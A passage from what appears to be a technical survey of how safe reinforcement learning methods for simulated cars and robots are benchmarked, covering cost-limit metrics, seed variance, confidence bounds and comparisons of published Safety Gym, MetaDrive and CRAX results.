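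| Idle | 0.5 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Late | 14 | 20 | 0.055 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.85 |

The ranking goes as follows:

1. Borderline is over the limit, so it comes last, even though it has the highest return.
2. Steady dominates Late, with a higher return and a lower cost rate. Late's lower final cost doesn't help it, because both policies meet the limit.
3. Steady has a higher return than Idle, but Idle has a lower cost rate, so neither dominates.
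4. The same is true of Late and Idle.

The rules therefore don't rank Idle above or below Steady or Late, even though its car barely moves. A policy that never moves and never incurs a cost would be even harder to beat, because no method can have a cost rate below 0.

There are two reasonable ways to rank these policies. The first follows the constrained problem and ranks feasible policies by return, which gives the order Steady, Late, Idle, Borderline. This makes sense if all training takes place in a simulator, where early collisions hurt nobody. The second applies to a robot that has to learn in the real world. Late's training might be unacceptable there, so the ranking has to include the cost rate. Researchers can then set a minimum return in advance, such as the return for reaching one goal per episode, which excludes Idle.

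The normalised figures can also be misleading. If PPO already meets the limit, the denominator of the violation formula is one millionth, and a method that exceeds the limit by 1 gets a violation of a million. Such a task doesn't belong in an average. The return formula needs a positive reference value. Tetteh and Fleming's average returns on the harder MetaDrive settings were negative, so the formula would rank worse returns higher there. With a reference return of −300, a return of −600 would get a normalised return of 2.

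### Violations during training

CRAX has a measure that separates steady runs from oscillating ones. Tomilin and colleagues define cumulative violation as

CumViol = 1 / (d (T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

where C(t) is the average episode cost when they test the policy after t training steps, and the integral runs from the start of training, T₀, to the end, T₁. The result is the average amount over the limit, as a fraction of the limit.

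Suppose Late had an episode cost of 125 for the first third of its training and 20 after that. Its average cost is then 55, which matches its cost rate of 0.055. For a third of training, its cost exceeded the limit of 25 by 100, which is four times the limit, so its cumulative violation is 4 × 1/3 = 1.33. The later safe episodes don't reduce this figure.

Of the two runs with a cost rate of 0.025, the one that stays at 25 has a cumulative violation of 0, while the one that alternates between 0 and 50 has 0.5. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) makes the same distinction theoretically. A sum that lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones can be zero even if the agent keeps violating the constraint, but a low enough bound on the sum of the excesses means that violations are small in most episodes.

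Cumulative violation has its own weaknesses. It scores a cost of 24 the same as a cost of 0. Because C(t) is an average over test episodes, safe episodes still offset unsafe ones in the same test. It also measures the policy in tests, while Ray and colleagues want a measure that covers everything the agent did in training, including its random exploration. Cumulative violation is worth reporting alongside the cost rate because each reflects something the other doesn't.

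Other studies report separately how often a method exceeds the limit and by how much. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* gives the share of training episodes over the limit and the average excess in those episodes. If all of Late's episodes match the averages above, these two figures are 33% and 100.

*CSPO* (2026) measures the share of training epochs over the limit and how long the method takes to get back under it. The share covers only epochs after the first 30% of the training budget. Most of Late's violations came earlier, so it would be over the limit in just 5% of the epochs counted. That window suits a study of stability late in training but would be misleading as a measure of safe exploration.

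### How averages hide failures

DSRL, the collection of recorded drives and other offline data, uses a different normalisation. Liu and colleagues define

normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

normalised cost = (C + ε) / (d + ε)

where R and C are the policy's average return and episode cost, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. The small number ε is 0 unless the limit itself is 0, so normalised cost is normally just the cost divided by the limit. A policy with a cost of 18 under a limit of 20 has a normalised cost of 0.9, and anything up to 1 passes.

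Liu and colleagues train each method at three cost limits and average the results. For example, a method might have costs of 14, 18 and 22 at limits of 10, 20 and 40.

| Limit | Episode cost | Normalised cost | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 1.40 | No |
| 20 | 18 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 40 | 22 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Average | | 0.95 | Looks safe |

The average is below 1, but the method exceeds the strictest limit by 40%. A reader who sees only 0.95 can't tell.

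Averaging over tasks can also hide a policy that exceeds the cost limit. In Liu and colleagues' MetaDrive results, a method that imitates only safe recordings has an average normalised cost of 0.58 over the nine tasks. On the hard road with sparse traffic, its cost is 3.25, more than three times the permitted cost, but the other eight tasks average 0.24.

Safety Gym's violation formula is better here because it sets costs under the limit to 0 before averaging. If we subtract 1 from each of the nine normalised costs and replace negative values with 0, the average is 0.25. The failure now shows, though one bad task could still produce the same average as nine slightly bad ones.

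Average returns can also hide failures on individual tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's average normalised return is 0.24 over Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks, but 0 on the six that use the four-legged Doggo robot. Papers that report an average should also give the results for each task, or at least the number of tasks on which each method meets the limit.

### Strict ranking or a plot over several limits

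A strict ranking is appropriate when the cost limit is a real requirement. If a designer can accept a cost of at most 25, a method with a cost of 27 has failed. But the ranking discards a lot of information, because it treats a cost of 27 the same as a cost of 200 and doesn't show how methods would compare under other limits.

Alternatively, we can train each method at several cost limits and plot its return against the cost it actually reached. Suppose we do this for Steady and Borderline.

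| Limit | Steady: return, cost | Borderline: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9, 14 | 13, 17 |
| 25 | 15, 24 | 19, 27 |
| 35 | 18, 34 | 21, 37 |

A strict ranking places Borderline below Steady at every limit, even though Borderline's curve lies above Steady's on a plot. For example, the car could choose randomly between Borderline's first two policies before each episode, using the first policy 30% of the time. Its average cost would then be 24, the same as Steady's at a limit of 25, but its average return would be 17.2 instead of Steady's 15.

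Borderline therefore has the better trade-off between return and cost, but its cost is consistently 2 above the target. Setting its training limit to 22 would probably fix this. The researcher would still have to retrain it and score it with new seeds, because a curve through three points doesn't show that a new policy will meet the limit.

*SafeOR-Gym* similarly starts by finding the Pareto-efficient methods. A method is Pareto-efficient if every method that beats it on return or violation does worse on the other. *SafeOR-Gym* then combines the two measures into one score using a weight α, and favours the method that scores highest over the largest range of α.

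We can apply this to the four methods by scoring each as α × normalised return − (1 − α) × normalised violation, using the Safety Gym figures from the earlier table. Only Steady and Borderline are Pareto-efficient. Borderline ranks first whenever α is above 0.24, which is 76% of the range, although it came last under the Safety Gym rules. *SafeOR-Gym* cautions that normalisation can shrink large violations and favour methods with high rewards. That happens here, because dividing by PPO's excess of 40 reduces Borderline's excess of 2 to 0.05.

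A study with a fixed limit should use the strict ranking for its main result and add the plot to show how the methods might perform under other limits. A weighted score is suitable only if exceeding the limit is a matter of degree.

A plot of average return against average violations can hide differences in the worst episodes. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) compared four training methods in a survival game where violations included killing harmless creatures. The methods were indistinguishable on such a plot, but when matched for return, they differed in their worst 10% of episodes. With a budget of one violation per episode, a method that applied the budget within each episode averaged 1.04 violations in its worst episodes, compared with 1.14 for a Lagrangian method and 2.20 for the best-matched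 fixed-weight method.

The same measures work for a car. Tetteh and Fleming report the violation rate, which is the share of episodes with a cost above the limit d, and the catastrophe rate, which is the share with a cost above 4d. If d is 25, an episode with a cost of 30 counts only towards the violation rate, and one with a cost of 130 counts towards both.

These measures need test episodes that continue after a collision, because otherwise the count is always 0 or 1. Singh and colleagues therefore tested every method in an environment where violations never ended the episode, including methods trained on episodes that ended early.

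### Costs close to the limit

The difference between Steady's 24 and Borderline's 27 could be due to chance. Suppose each figure is the average cost over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 5 across seeds. The 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 2.26 × 5/√10, or about 3.6, which gives 20.4 to 27.6 for Steady and 23.4 to 30.6 for Borderline. Both intervals include the limit of 25, so the experiment hasn't shown whether either method meets it.

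Steady would need about 100 seeds for its interval to fall entirely below 25. Training with a lower cost limit would require fewer seeds. If Steady's cost fell to 20 with the same spread, ten seeds would give an interval of 16.4 to 23.6, and the method would clearly pass, though with some loss of return.

The interval has to reflect differences between seeds, because episodes driven by the same policy share its faults. Tetteh and Fleming use a seed-level bootstrap, which works as follows:

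1. Draw as many seeds as the experiment has, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Calculate the average for that draw.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

One study compares two methods by drawing seeds for each and calculating the difference in their results. In the hardest MetaDrive setting, the new method's catastrophe rate was 12.2 percentage points lower, with an interval from 3.2 to 21.8. Retraining the new method with the same settings changed its catastrophe rate by 8.2 points. The study therefore considers the direction of the effect detectable but its size imprecise.

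With three seeds, a bootstrap has only ten distinct combinations to draw from, so it can't make up for too few training runs.

### Seeds that fail

Suppose a method is trained with five seeds, and the resulting policies have episode costs of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 74. The average is 24, so the method passes a limit of 25, but one policy has almost three times the permitted cost. Someone who trains the method once and puts the result on a robot could get a policy like that one.

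On the harder Car Goal task, Keswani and colleagues mark their method as safe and report a mean normalised cost of 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three training runs. Costs can't be negative, so three runs can have that mean and spread only if one is at about 1.9 and the others are close to 0. One of the three policies therefore had nearly twice the permitted cost in its test episodes.

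Some studies use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. This is sensible for return, where one lucky run can distort an average, but for safety it can remove the high-cost runs that matter most. In the example with five seeds, dropping the lowest and highest gives an average cost of 12.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the interquartile mean together with the lowest share of safe episodes for any seed. It tests each of ten seeds for 1,000 episodes, so a single bad policy would be visible. A study with fewer seeds can report every seed's cost.

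### No collisions in 128 episodes

A count of zero has no spread from which to build an interval, so the earlier estimate of 3/n for n collision-free episodes comes from a different calculation. Tomilin and colleagues test each CRAX policy for 128 episodes. Suppose a car drives 128 independent test episodes without hitting a pedestrian. If the true chance of a hit in each episode is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹²⁸. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

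p = 1 − 0.05^(1/128) ≈ 0.023

The result is therefore compatible with a hit in 2.3% of episodes, or about one in 43. One hit in 128 episodes would raise the upper bound to about 3.7%.

If each episode covered 300 metres, the car drove 38.4 kilometres. The upper bound is then roughly 3/38.4, or 0.08 hits per kilometre, which is about one every 13 kilometres. So even though the results table shows zero hits, the true rate could be as high as this, which would be unacceptable on a real street.

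The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. Suppose the test has only 16 layouts, each repeated eight times, and both the policy and the simulator behave identically on every repeat. The 128 episodes then contain only 16 separate results, and the upper bound rises to 17%.

The bound applies to one trained policy, not to every policy the method might produce. Ten seeds with 128 clean episodes each would give a pooled bound of 0.23%, but only for the average of those ten policies. One of them could still be much worse, since a policy that hits someone in 2% of episodes has about an 8% chance of completing 128 episodes without hitting anyone.

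Having no hits is also weak evidence of safety if the car rarely encountered pedestrians. Idle would probably have no hits in 128 episodes either. If researchers log how often a pedestrian crossed the car's path, they can calculate the bound per encounter, which is harder to improve by staying still.

### What a report should state

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Return | Final average, and any crash penalties in the reward |
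| Episode cost | Final average, cost limit, share of episodes over the limit, and average of the worst 10% |
| Training | Number of steps, cost rate and cumulative violation |
| Progress | Route completion or goals reached, and share of episodes in which the car barely moves |
| Collisions | Count for each type, number of episodes, total distance, and an upper bound for any count of zero |
| Seeds | Return and cost for every seed, and intervals based on seeds |
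| Averages over tasks | Results for each task and limit, and the reference values used to normalise them |
| Testing | How the policy chose its actions, which saved version was tested, and whether layouts were new |

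## What published comparisons have found

### The Safety Gym results of 2019

Ray and colleagues published the first large comparison on the Car tasks when they introduced Safety Gym. They trained five methods on the six constrained Car tasks, with three seeds, 10 million steps per run and a cost limit of 25. Two of the methods use TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), which predates PPO and also keeps each new policy close to the last one. The table averages the six tasks and gives each figure as a fraction of PPO's. Violation is the amount by which the final episode cost exceeds the limit.

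| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.16 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.37 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| CPO | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

PPO-Lagrangian's return was almost two-thirds lower than PPO's, but it eliminated nearly all of the violation. CPO's return was more than twice PPO-Lagrangian's, but it still exceeded the limit by about a third of PPO's excess. CPO therefore ranks below PPO-Lagrangian under the Safety Gym rules.

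This result contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, in which CPO stayed close to its limits and a Lagrangian method kept to them less consistently during training. Joshua Achiam was an author of both papers, so the difference didn't come from a rival group running CPO badly. Ray and colleagues infer that the Safety Gym tasks are harder than the earlier ones.

The 2017 version of CPO also had a second network, which Ray and colleagues left out. It predicted upcoming failures, and these predictions shaped the cost to give the agent some warning. Ray and colleagues also tuned all the methods by hand and warned that the results don't show each method's best performance. The 2019 results are therefore good evidence that plain CPO struggles in Safety Gym, but they don't show that the 2017 results were wrong.

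Three seeds are few, but each average covers 18 runs, and the gap between a violation of 0.004 and one of 0.36 is too large to be due to chance. The averages do, however, combine difficulty levels with very different results. Over all three robots, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.35 of PPO's at level 1 but only 0.13 at level 2. A later method tested only at level 1 will therefore tend to look better than the 2019 averages even if it is no better.

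### The same tasks in Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained methods on Safety-Gymnasium in 2023, with the cost limit still at 25. The table shows six of them on the level 1 Car tasks. Each cell gives the return as a fraction of PPO's, then the episode cost, calculated by multiplying the published cost-to-limit ratio by 25. RCPO (Reward Constrained Policy Optimization) is another Lagrangian method.

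| Method | Goal | Button | Circle | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00, 60 | 1.00, 402 | 1.00, 211 | 1.00, 179 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.43, 10 | 0.01, 12 | 0.81, 21 | 0.46, 20 |
| PPO with a PID Lagrangian | 0.03, 62 | −0.10, 10 | 1.61, 45 | 0.03, 12 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.82, 27 | −0.04, 27 | 1.69, 69 | 1.38, 18 |
| RCPO | 0.55, 22 | −0.19, 43 | 1.70, 78 | 1.11, 36 |
| CPO | 0.78, 41 | 0.08, 44 | 1.67, 78 | 0.83, 29 |
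| FOCOPS | 0.52, 23 | 0.04, 30 | 0.84, 28 | 0.29, 9 |

Of the eight methods, only PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on all four tasks, and CPO met it on none. The main result of 2019 therefore also held in new code with a retuned car. Across all 20 navigation tasks and five robots, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit 14 times and the next best method met it 11 times.

Some methods met the cost limit without doing the task. In Car Button, the two methods that met it had returns of 0.01 and −0.10. PPO acted unsafely on 40% of steps, and no constrained method learned to press the buttons while staying within the limit, so on this evidence the task was unsolved in 2023.

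Some of the other figures suggest that the methods needed more tuning or training. In Car Push, TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit and its return was 38% higher than PPO's, so PPO's return is a poor guide to the highest return possible in that task. In Car Goal, the PID version had a return close to zero and a slightly higher cost than PPO. A method designed to steady the multiplier shouldn't do worse than one that ignores cost, so this looks more like failed training than a fair test of the method.

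Ji and colleagues also ran some methods in other researchers' code, and the results changed a lot. In Car Goal, FOCOPS had a cost of 23 in SafePO, the library released with Safety-Gymnasium, and 61 in the original FOCOPS code, so whether it passes depends on the code used. Across three libraries, CPO's return ranged from 0.46 to 0.94 of PPO's, and its cost ranged from 31 to 62. It failed in all three, so a bug in one library doesn't explain the failure.

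The ranking also changed with the vehicle, so results for the two-wheeled Car don't carry over reliably to other vehicles, even in the same arena. On the Goal task with Racecar, which steers like a real car, TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 1.19 and a cost of 19, while PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.26 and a cost of 13. On the Button task with Racecar, all eight methods exceeded the cost limit.

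### SafeDreamer and costs near zero

The methods so far learn only from what happens in the simulator. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, also train a world model, a network that predicts how observations, rewards and costs will follow from the agent's actions. One version of the method uses the world model to plan each move:

1. It samples about 500 possible action sequences, each 15 steps long, and predicts their rewards and costs.
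2. If enough sequences stay within the cost limit, it picks the ones with the highest reward among them. Otherwise it picks the ones with the lowest cost.
3. It samples new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the selection, six times in all.
4. It carries out the first action of a sequence drawn from the final round, then plans again.

Planning at every step is slow, so another version uses a Lagrangian method to train a policy on the world model's predictions, and this policy can act without planning.

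On five camera-based Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including Car Goal, the second version earned about the same return as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% less cost. Each result comes from five runs of 2 million steps. Huang and colleagues also report higher returns and lower costs than the model-free methods on a version of Car Goal without cameras.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the world model. When Huang and colleagues stopped training it to reconstruct what the agent sees, the cost in Point Goal no longer fell, presumably because a model that can't represent the hazards can't predict when the robot will enter them.

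But the set-up differs from the earlier comparisons. The usual cost limit is 2 instead of 25, and the agent repeats each action for four steps, so it makes 250 decisions in a 1,000-step episode. The camera version has front and rear views. The version without cameras uses modified sensor readings and calculates the cost from the observations its world model predicts. This gives the agent an advantage, because it doesn't have to learn what counts as unsafe from the cost signal alone.

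Huang and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving the model-free baselines larger networks and the same cost limit of 2. But these methods normally run with a limit of 25, and a poor result at 2 is weak evidence of how they perform at 25. SafeDreamer's results are best read as evidence that a world model helps when the aim is almost no cost.

The experiment on FormulaOne, Safety-Gymnasium's racetrack, involves something closer to a car. SafeDreamer had a return of 25.3 and a cost of 0.43. DreamerV3, the method it builds on, ignores cost and had a return of 32.2 and a cost of 56.4. SafeDreamer's return was therefore 79% of DreamerV3's, and its cost was 99% lower.

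The other experiment adds a cost for skidding to Car-Racing, a two-dimensional game. SafeDreamer cut the cost from 580 to 0.04 and lost less than 2% of the return. Skidding therefore added little to the return, which makes the task a weak test of how well a method trades return for safety.

### Which Car results can be compared

The table puts these results next to those of two later studies from earlier in this report.

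| Study | Task | Result | Cost limit | Steps and altered settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | Six Car tasks | PPO-Lagrangian: 0.37 of PPO's return, almost no violation | 25 | 10 million steps, original car |
| Ji and colleagues | Car Goal 1 | PPO-Lagrangian: 0.43 of PPO's return, cost 10 | 25 | Retuned car |
| Huang and colleagues | Car Goal 1 | SafeDreamer: cost near 0 | 2 with cameras, 0 without | 2 million steps with cameras, repeated actions, altered observations |
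| Chirra and colleagues (2024) | Car Goal | Learned cost: return 24.3, cost 41.3 | 40 | Script labels each step as safe or unsafe |
| Gao and colleagues (2025) | Navigation tasks including Car Circle | EVO: cost under 25, return similar to CPO's | 25 | Safety margin for the worst episodes |

No two rows are directly comparable. The first two look the most alike, with the same method, the same limit and similar returns, but one averages six tasks and the other covers only one, the cars have different physical parameters, and each return is relative to a different PPO baseline. Any of these differences could explain a gain from 0.37 to 0.43.

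Comparisons within a single study are much safer. The 2019 and 2023 studies each ran PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on the same tasks, so it is reasonable to conclude that PPO-Lagrangian kept to the limit better in both.

The newest Car results are no easier to compare. COX-Q's 2026 tests on Car Button used a longer time step, and the offline method that Keswani, Kumar and colleagues tested the same year learned from recordings. Researchers have produced many new methods since 2019, but these scores can't show how much better the best method is now. Measuring that would require running the old and new methods together on an unmodified task, with equal tuning.

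### Success rates and costs in MetaDrive

*SafeRL-Kit* compared five safe methods in MetaDrive in 2022, with five seeds and twice the original traffic density. A year later, Zhang and colleagues published results from the same toolkit and added TD3, an off-policy method, as a reference. The table combines both sets of results with SafeDreamer's and Hu and colleagues' from 2024.

| Study | Method | Arrival rate | Episode cost | Steps and roads |
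|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | TD3 | 80% | About 19 | 1 million steps |
| *SafeRL-Kit* | Recovery RL | 78% | 14.2 | 1 million steps, doubled traffic |
| *SafeRL-Kit* | Off-policy Lagrangian | 74% | 9.2 | Same |
| *SafeRL-Kit* | Safety layer | 73% | 12.9 | Same |
| *SafeRL-Kit* | Exact Penalty Optimization | 73% | 4.3 | Same |
| *SafeRL-Kit* | Feasible Actor-Critic | 68% | 3.3 | Same |
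| Huang and colleagues | SafeDreamer | 100% | 2.2 | 4 million steps, one road for training and testing |
| Huang and colleagues | PPO with reward shaping | 72% | 14.1 | Same road |
| Hu and colleagues | Long- and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.3 | Unseen roads |
| Hu and colleagues | PPO-Lagrangian | 63% | 2.6 | Unseen roads |

The first six rows are comparable. Zhang and colleagues report cost as a percentage of steps, but for the methods that appear in both papers, each percentage matches the episode cost divided by 500, so TD3's 3.81% corresponds to an episode cost of about 19.

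In these six rows, cost varies much more than arrival rate. The 95% intervals for arrival rate extend about 5 percentage points either way, so most of the methods are hard to tell apart on that measure. Feasible Actor-Critic, which learns a separate multiplier for each state, had less than a quarter of the cost of Recovery RL, which hands control to a cautious second policy when it predicts danger, and the intervals for these two costs are far apart. The Lagrangian method's cost interval runs from about 4 to 14, so its exact place in the ranking is uncertain.

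None of the methods reached zero cost, which was the goal. Even the best had more than three unsafe steps per episode, although the limit was 0.1 on predicted discounted cost for four of the methods and 0.02 on the next step's cost for the safety layer. *SafeRL-Kit* also put the costs into TD3's reward to make the task learnable, so TD3 isn't a clean unconstrained baseline.

Zhang and colleagues also introduced a method that is very similar to Exact Penalty Optimization but then corrects each action to lower its predicted cost. The corrections helped in a speed-limit task, but in MetaDrive the method's results in the table were almost identical to those of Exact Penalty Optimization. The MetaDrive results therefore don't justify adding the correction step, which makes each decision take about five times as long.

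### SafeDreamer's perfect arrival rate

Huang and colleagues trained and tested SafeDreamer on the same road, which made their tests easier than those in *SafeRL-Kit*. Its arrival rate of 100% and cost of 2.2 are far better than any result in *SafeRL-Kit*, but the comparison isn't like for like. They moved the other vehicles at the start of each episode, so the agent couldn't just memorise a sequence of steering commands, though it could still learn every bend. They describe it pausing for dense traffic and driving on when the road cleared. The result shows that the agent can handle new traffic on a road it knows, but not whether it can drive on one it hasn't seen.

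The SafeDreamer result comes from only ten test drives. Even if all ten succeed, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true arrival rate is only about 74%. SafeDreamer is probably better than the PPO baseline, but ten drives are too few to conclude that it always arrives.

The baseline is PPO with fixed crash penalties in its reward. Huang and colleagues don't say how many steps it trained for or how many penalty weights they tried. A Lagrangian method on the same road would have been a more useful comparison, because it would have helped separate the benefit of the world model from the benefit of handling the constraint properly. SafeDreamer's cost was slightly above zero, and if the usual limit of 2 applied in MetaDrive, the policy narrowly failed to meet it.

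Hu and colleagues' tests on unseen roads are better evidence of general driving ability, even though the arrival rate is lower. Their costs can't be ranked against the others because the traffic, the termination rule and the limit may all differ.

Recent results are inconclusive. Some of the improvement in Tetteh and Fleming's 2026 study may have come from cars that did very little. The offline DSRL studies use a different cost function, and their limits differ from one study to another.

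### Seven methods in CRAX

In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues used CRAX to run the largest recent comparison. They trained seven safe RL methods and PPO on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with ten seeds, 500 million steps per run and a cost limit of 25. None of the robots was a car. The navigation tasks used the Point robot, and the others used walking robots and a robot arm.

The table counts results over all 24 combinations of task and level. A method wins if it has the highest return among those with a cost below 25.

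| Method | Wins | Cost below 25 |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 17 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 of 24 |
| CRPO | 3 | 14 of 24 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 23 of 24 |
| PPO | 2 | 3 of 24 |
| PPO with a PID Lagrangian | 1 | 19 of 24 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 12 of 24 |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 6 of 24 |

CRPO improves the return when the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces the cost when it isn't, without using a multiplier. PPO-Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's observations.

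No method was clearly best. P3O won most often but broke the limit in seven cases. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in all but one case but rarely had the highest return. PPO-Lagrangian is a good starting point for anyone who needs a first policy that probably meets the limit, and P3O and FOCOPS are also worth trying if there is time to test several methods.

A count of wins does not show how large each win was. PPO's two wins came on tasks that hardly tested the constraint. The default PPO clip setting limited the performance of several methods on Point Push, so some of FOCOPS's wins might disappear with better tuning.

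FOCOPS did best on the Goal and Push tasks and the robot arm, and worst on several tasks that require walking forwards. Goal and Push are the closest of these to driving, but those results aren't enough to recommend FOCOPS for a car. When Ji and colleagues tested FOCOPS on Car, it met the limit only in Goal and Push, and its return in Push was lower than PPO-Lagrangian's. Point is also easier to steer than Car, so a ranking on Point isn't a good substitute for a test with Car.

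One CRAX result suggests that the low returns of 2019 weren't inevitable. In a sample episode of the easiest Point Goal task, CRPO reached 31 goals while avoiding most of the hazards, compared with 33 for PPO, which drove straight through them. That gap is much smaller than the two-thirds of the return lost in the 2019 Car tests. The robot, the layout and the amount of training all differ from those tests, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a car.

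On the easiest Goal, Push and Circle tasks in CRAX, every method that Tomilin and colleagues tried earned less reward from camera images than from sensor readings, and the constrained methods didn't reliably meet the cost limit. On the other five tasks, even PPO learned nothing useful from images. This matters for driving research because a real car isn't given a list of labelled hazards.

### Predicting the next violation on recorded roads

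Most of the driving results above come from computer-generated roads, but Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) used recordings of real traffic in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*. They took 5,000 training scenes and 1,000 validation scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and the same number of each from NuPlan's Boston recordings. The agent drove through these scenes in MetaDrive, with background traffic that could react to it.

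The Waymo scenes averaged 85 vehicles, 12 pedestrians and 130 metres of road. The NuPlan scenes averaged 52 vehicles, 22 pedestrians and 90 metres. Hitting a vehicle, hitting a pedestrian and leaving the road each incurred a cost of 2.

The method being tested gives the agent a forecast of when it will next do something unsafe. After each drive, the training program labels every recorded state with the number of steps until the next violation. If a car leaves the road at step 60, the state at step 50 is labeled 10 and the state at step 59 is labeled 1. States with no violation within a fixed horizon all go in the last category.

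The program groups the labels into bins and trains a small network to predict the probability of each bin from the current state. The agent gets these probabilities along with its usual sensor readings. The reward, the cost and the constrained training method stay the same, so the forecast can be added to many existing methods.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya added it to five. Each table cell gives the success rate and average cost on the validation scenes. TRPO-PID uses a PID Lagrangian, and OnCRPO is a version of CRPO.

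| Method | Waymo, no forecast | Waymo, forecast | NuPlan, no forecast | NuPlan, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 88%, 2.00 | 82%, 1.52 | 79%, 3.26 | 78%, 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81%, 2.03 | 90%, 1.54 | 72%, 1.57 | 66%, 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 67%, 1.15 | 92%, 1.22 | 52%, 2.49 | 71%, 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 82%, 2.61 | 83%, 1.60 | 92%, 1.56 | 74%, 3.52 |
| P3O | 89%, 1.96 | 93%, 1.25 | 78%, 3.24 | 85%, 2.75 |

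On Waymo, the forecast lowered cost for four of the five methods and raised success for four of the five. PPO-Lagrangian, OnCRPO and P3O improved on both measures.

The NuPlan results are much more mixed. With the forecast, only P3O improved on both success rate and cost. TRPO-PID succeeded more often, but its cost more than doubled. OnCRPO, which had the highest success rate of all ten agents on NuPlan without the forecast, got worse on both measures. Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that the benefit depends on the method and the dataset. The NuPlan results don't support a general claim that the forecast makes driving safer, so anyone planning to use it should test it with their own method first.

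The lowest cost on Waymo is also misleading. TRPO-PID without the forecast had a cost of 1.15, but it left the road in 36% of scenes and reached its destination in only 67%. With the forecast, its cost was slightly higher, but it left the road in 12% of scenes and reached its destination in 92%.

Most scenes include pedestrians, which makes this one of the few constrained driving comparisons that could measure harm to people. But the combined cost doesn't distinguish hitting a pedestrian from hitting a parked car or the edge of the road, so readers can't tell from the table whether the forecast protected pedestrians. The spread in the table is across scenes, so it doesn't measure how much the results would change if the agents were retrained.

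The forecasting network's speed is also a practical problem. It takes an average of 52 milliseconds per prediction, which Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe as minimal, but MetaDrive's default step is 100 milliseconds. A real car making decisions at that rate would spend about half its available time on the forecast, although faster hardware or a smaller network could reduce this.

### Unseen roads and a second dataset

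The validation scenes test whether an agent can drive on new roads from the same dataset. Keswani and Bhattacharyya also tested agents trained on one dataset in the other, with no extra training. Agents trained on Waymo did better on NuPlan than agents trained on NuPlan did on Waymo. Agents with the forecast transferred better than those without it.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya link the first result to Waymo's greater diversity. An easier test set doesn't seem to explain it, since four of the five methods without the forecast had lower success rates on NuPlan even after training there. But Waymo also has longer routes and more vehicles, and with only two datasets it's hard to tell which difference matters.

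Transfer between datasets is stronger evidence of generalization than success on a new layout from the same generator. Safety Gym changes its layout every episode, so agents must handle new positions, but the hazards always behave the same way. Generated MetaDrive roads have a similar weakness, since training on more of them didn't improve driving in Waymo scenes. MetaUrban's unseen scenes also change the type of pavement, so they are a somewhat harder test.

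The Waymo and NuPlan tests use the same simulator, with the same car physics, lidar and cost function. The agent also gets ten waypoints along a reference route, so it doesn't have to work out where the road goes. The test can show that a policy handles another city's traffic, but not that it could recognise that traffic through a camera in the rain.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested one part of this by adding Gaussian noise to the lidar readings, using 500 Waymo scenes for each noise level. They report that the forecast made the agents more robust. This is encouraging, but Gaussian noise only shifts readings by random amounts. Real sensors also fail in ways that are harder to handle, such as missing a pedestrian in dark clothing for several seconds.

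### A second simulator

Researchers sometimes test a method in two simulators and describe the result as generalisation. It matters whether they move the trained policy or train a new one. Huang and colleagues trained separate SafeDreamer agents for Safety-Gymnasium, MetaDrive and Car-Racing, and the COX-Q study likewise trained new agents for the SMARTS traffic simulator. These results show that the methods can learn several tasks, but not that a policy trained in one simulator would be safe in another.

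To test the policy itself, researchers would freeze its network and run it in the second simulator with the same kinds of sensor readings and controls. If it then started hitting things, it had probably learned to rely on some detail of the first simulator, such as how quickly the tyres grip or how other drivers brake. Success would be good evidence that the policy doesn't depend on those details. It still wouldn't prove much about real roads, because both simulators could be unrealistic in the same way. For example, pedestrians in both might always wait for a gap.

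An easy first test would use Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, whose cars differ slightly. Researchers could take a policy trained in one and run it in the other, after checking that the observations match. A large rise in cost from such a small change would cast doubt on any plan to use the policy on a physical robot.

### Physical vehicles

The strongest test uses a real vehicle, but there is little evidence from such tests. The Safety Gym, *SafeRL-Kit*, SafeDreamer and CRAX results above all come from simulation. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Safety-Gymnasium results may not transfer well to complex real-world applications, and they leave tests on physical robots to future work.

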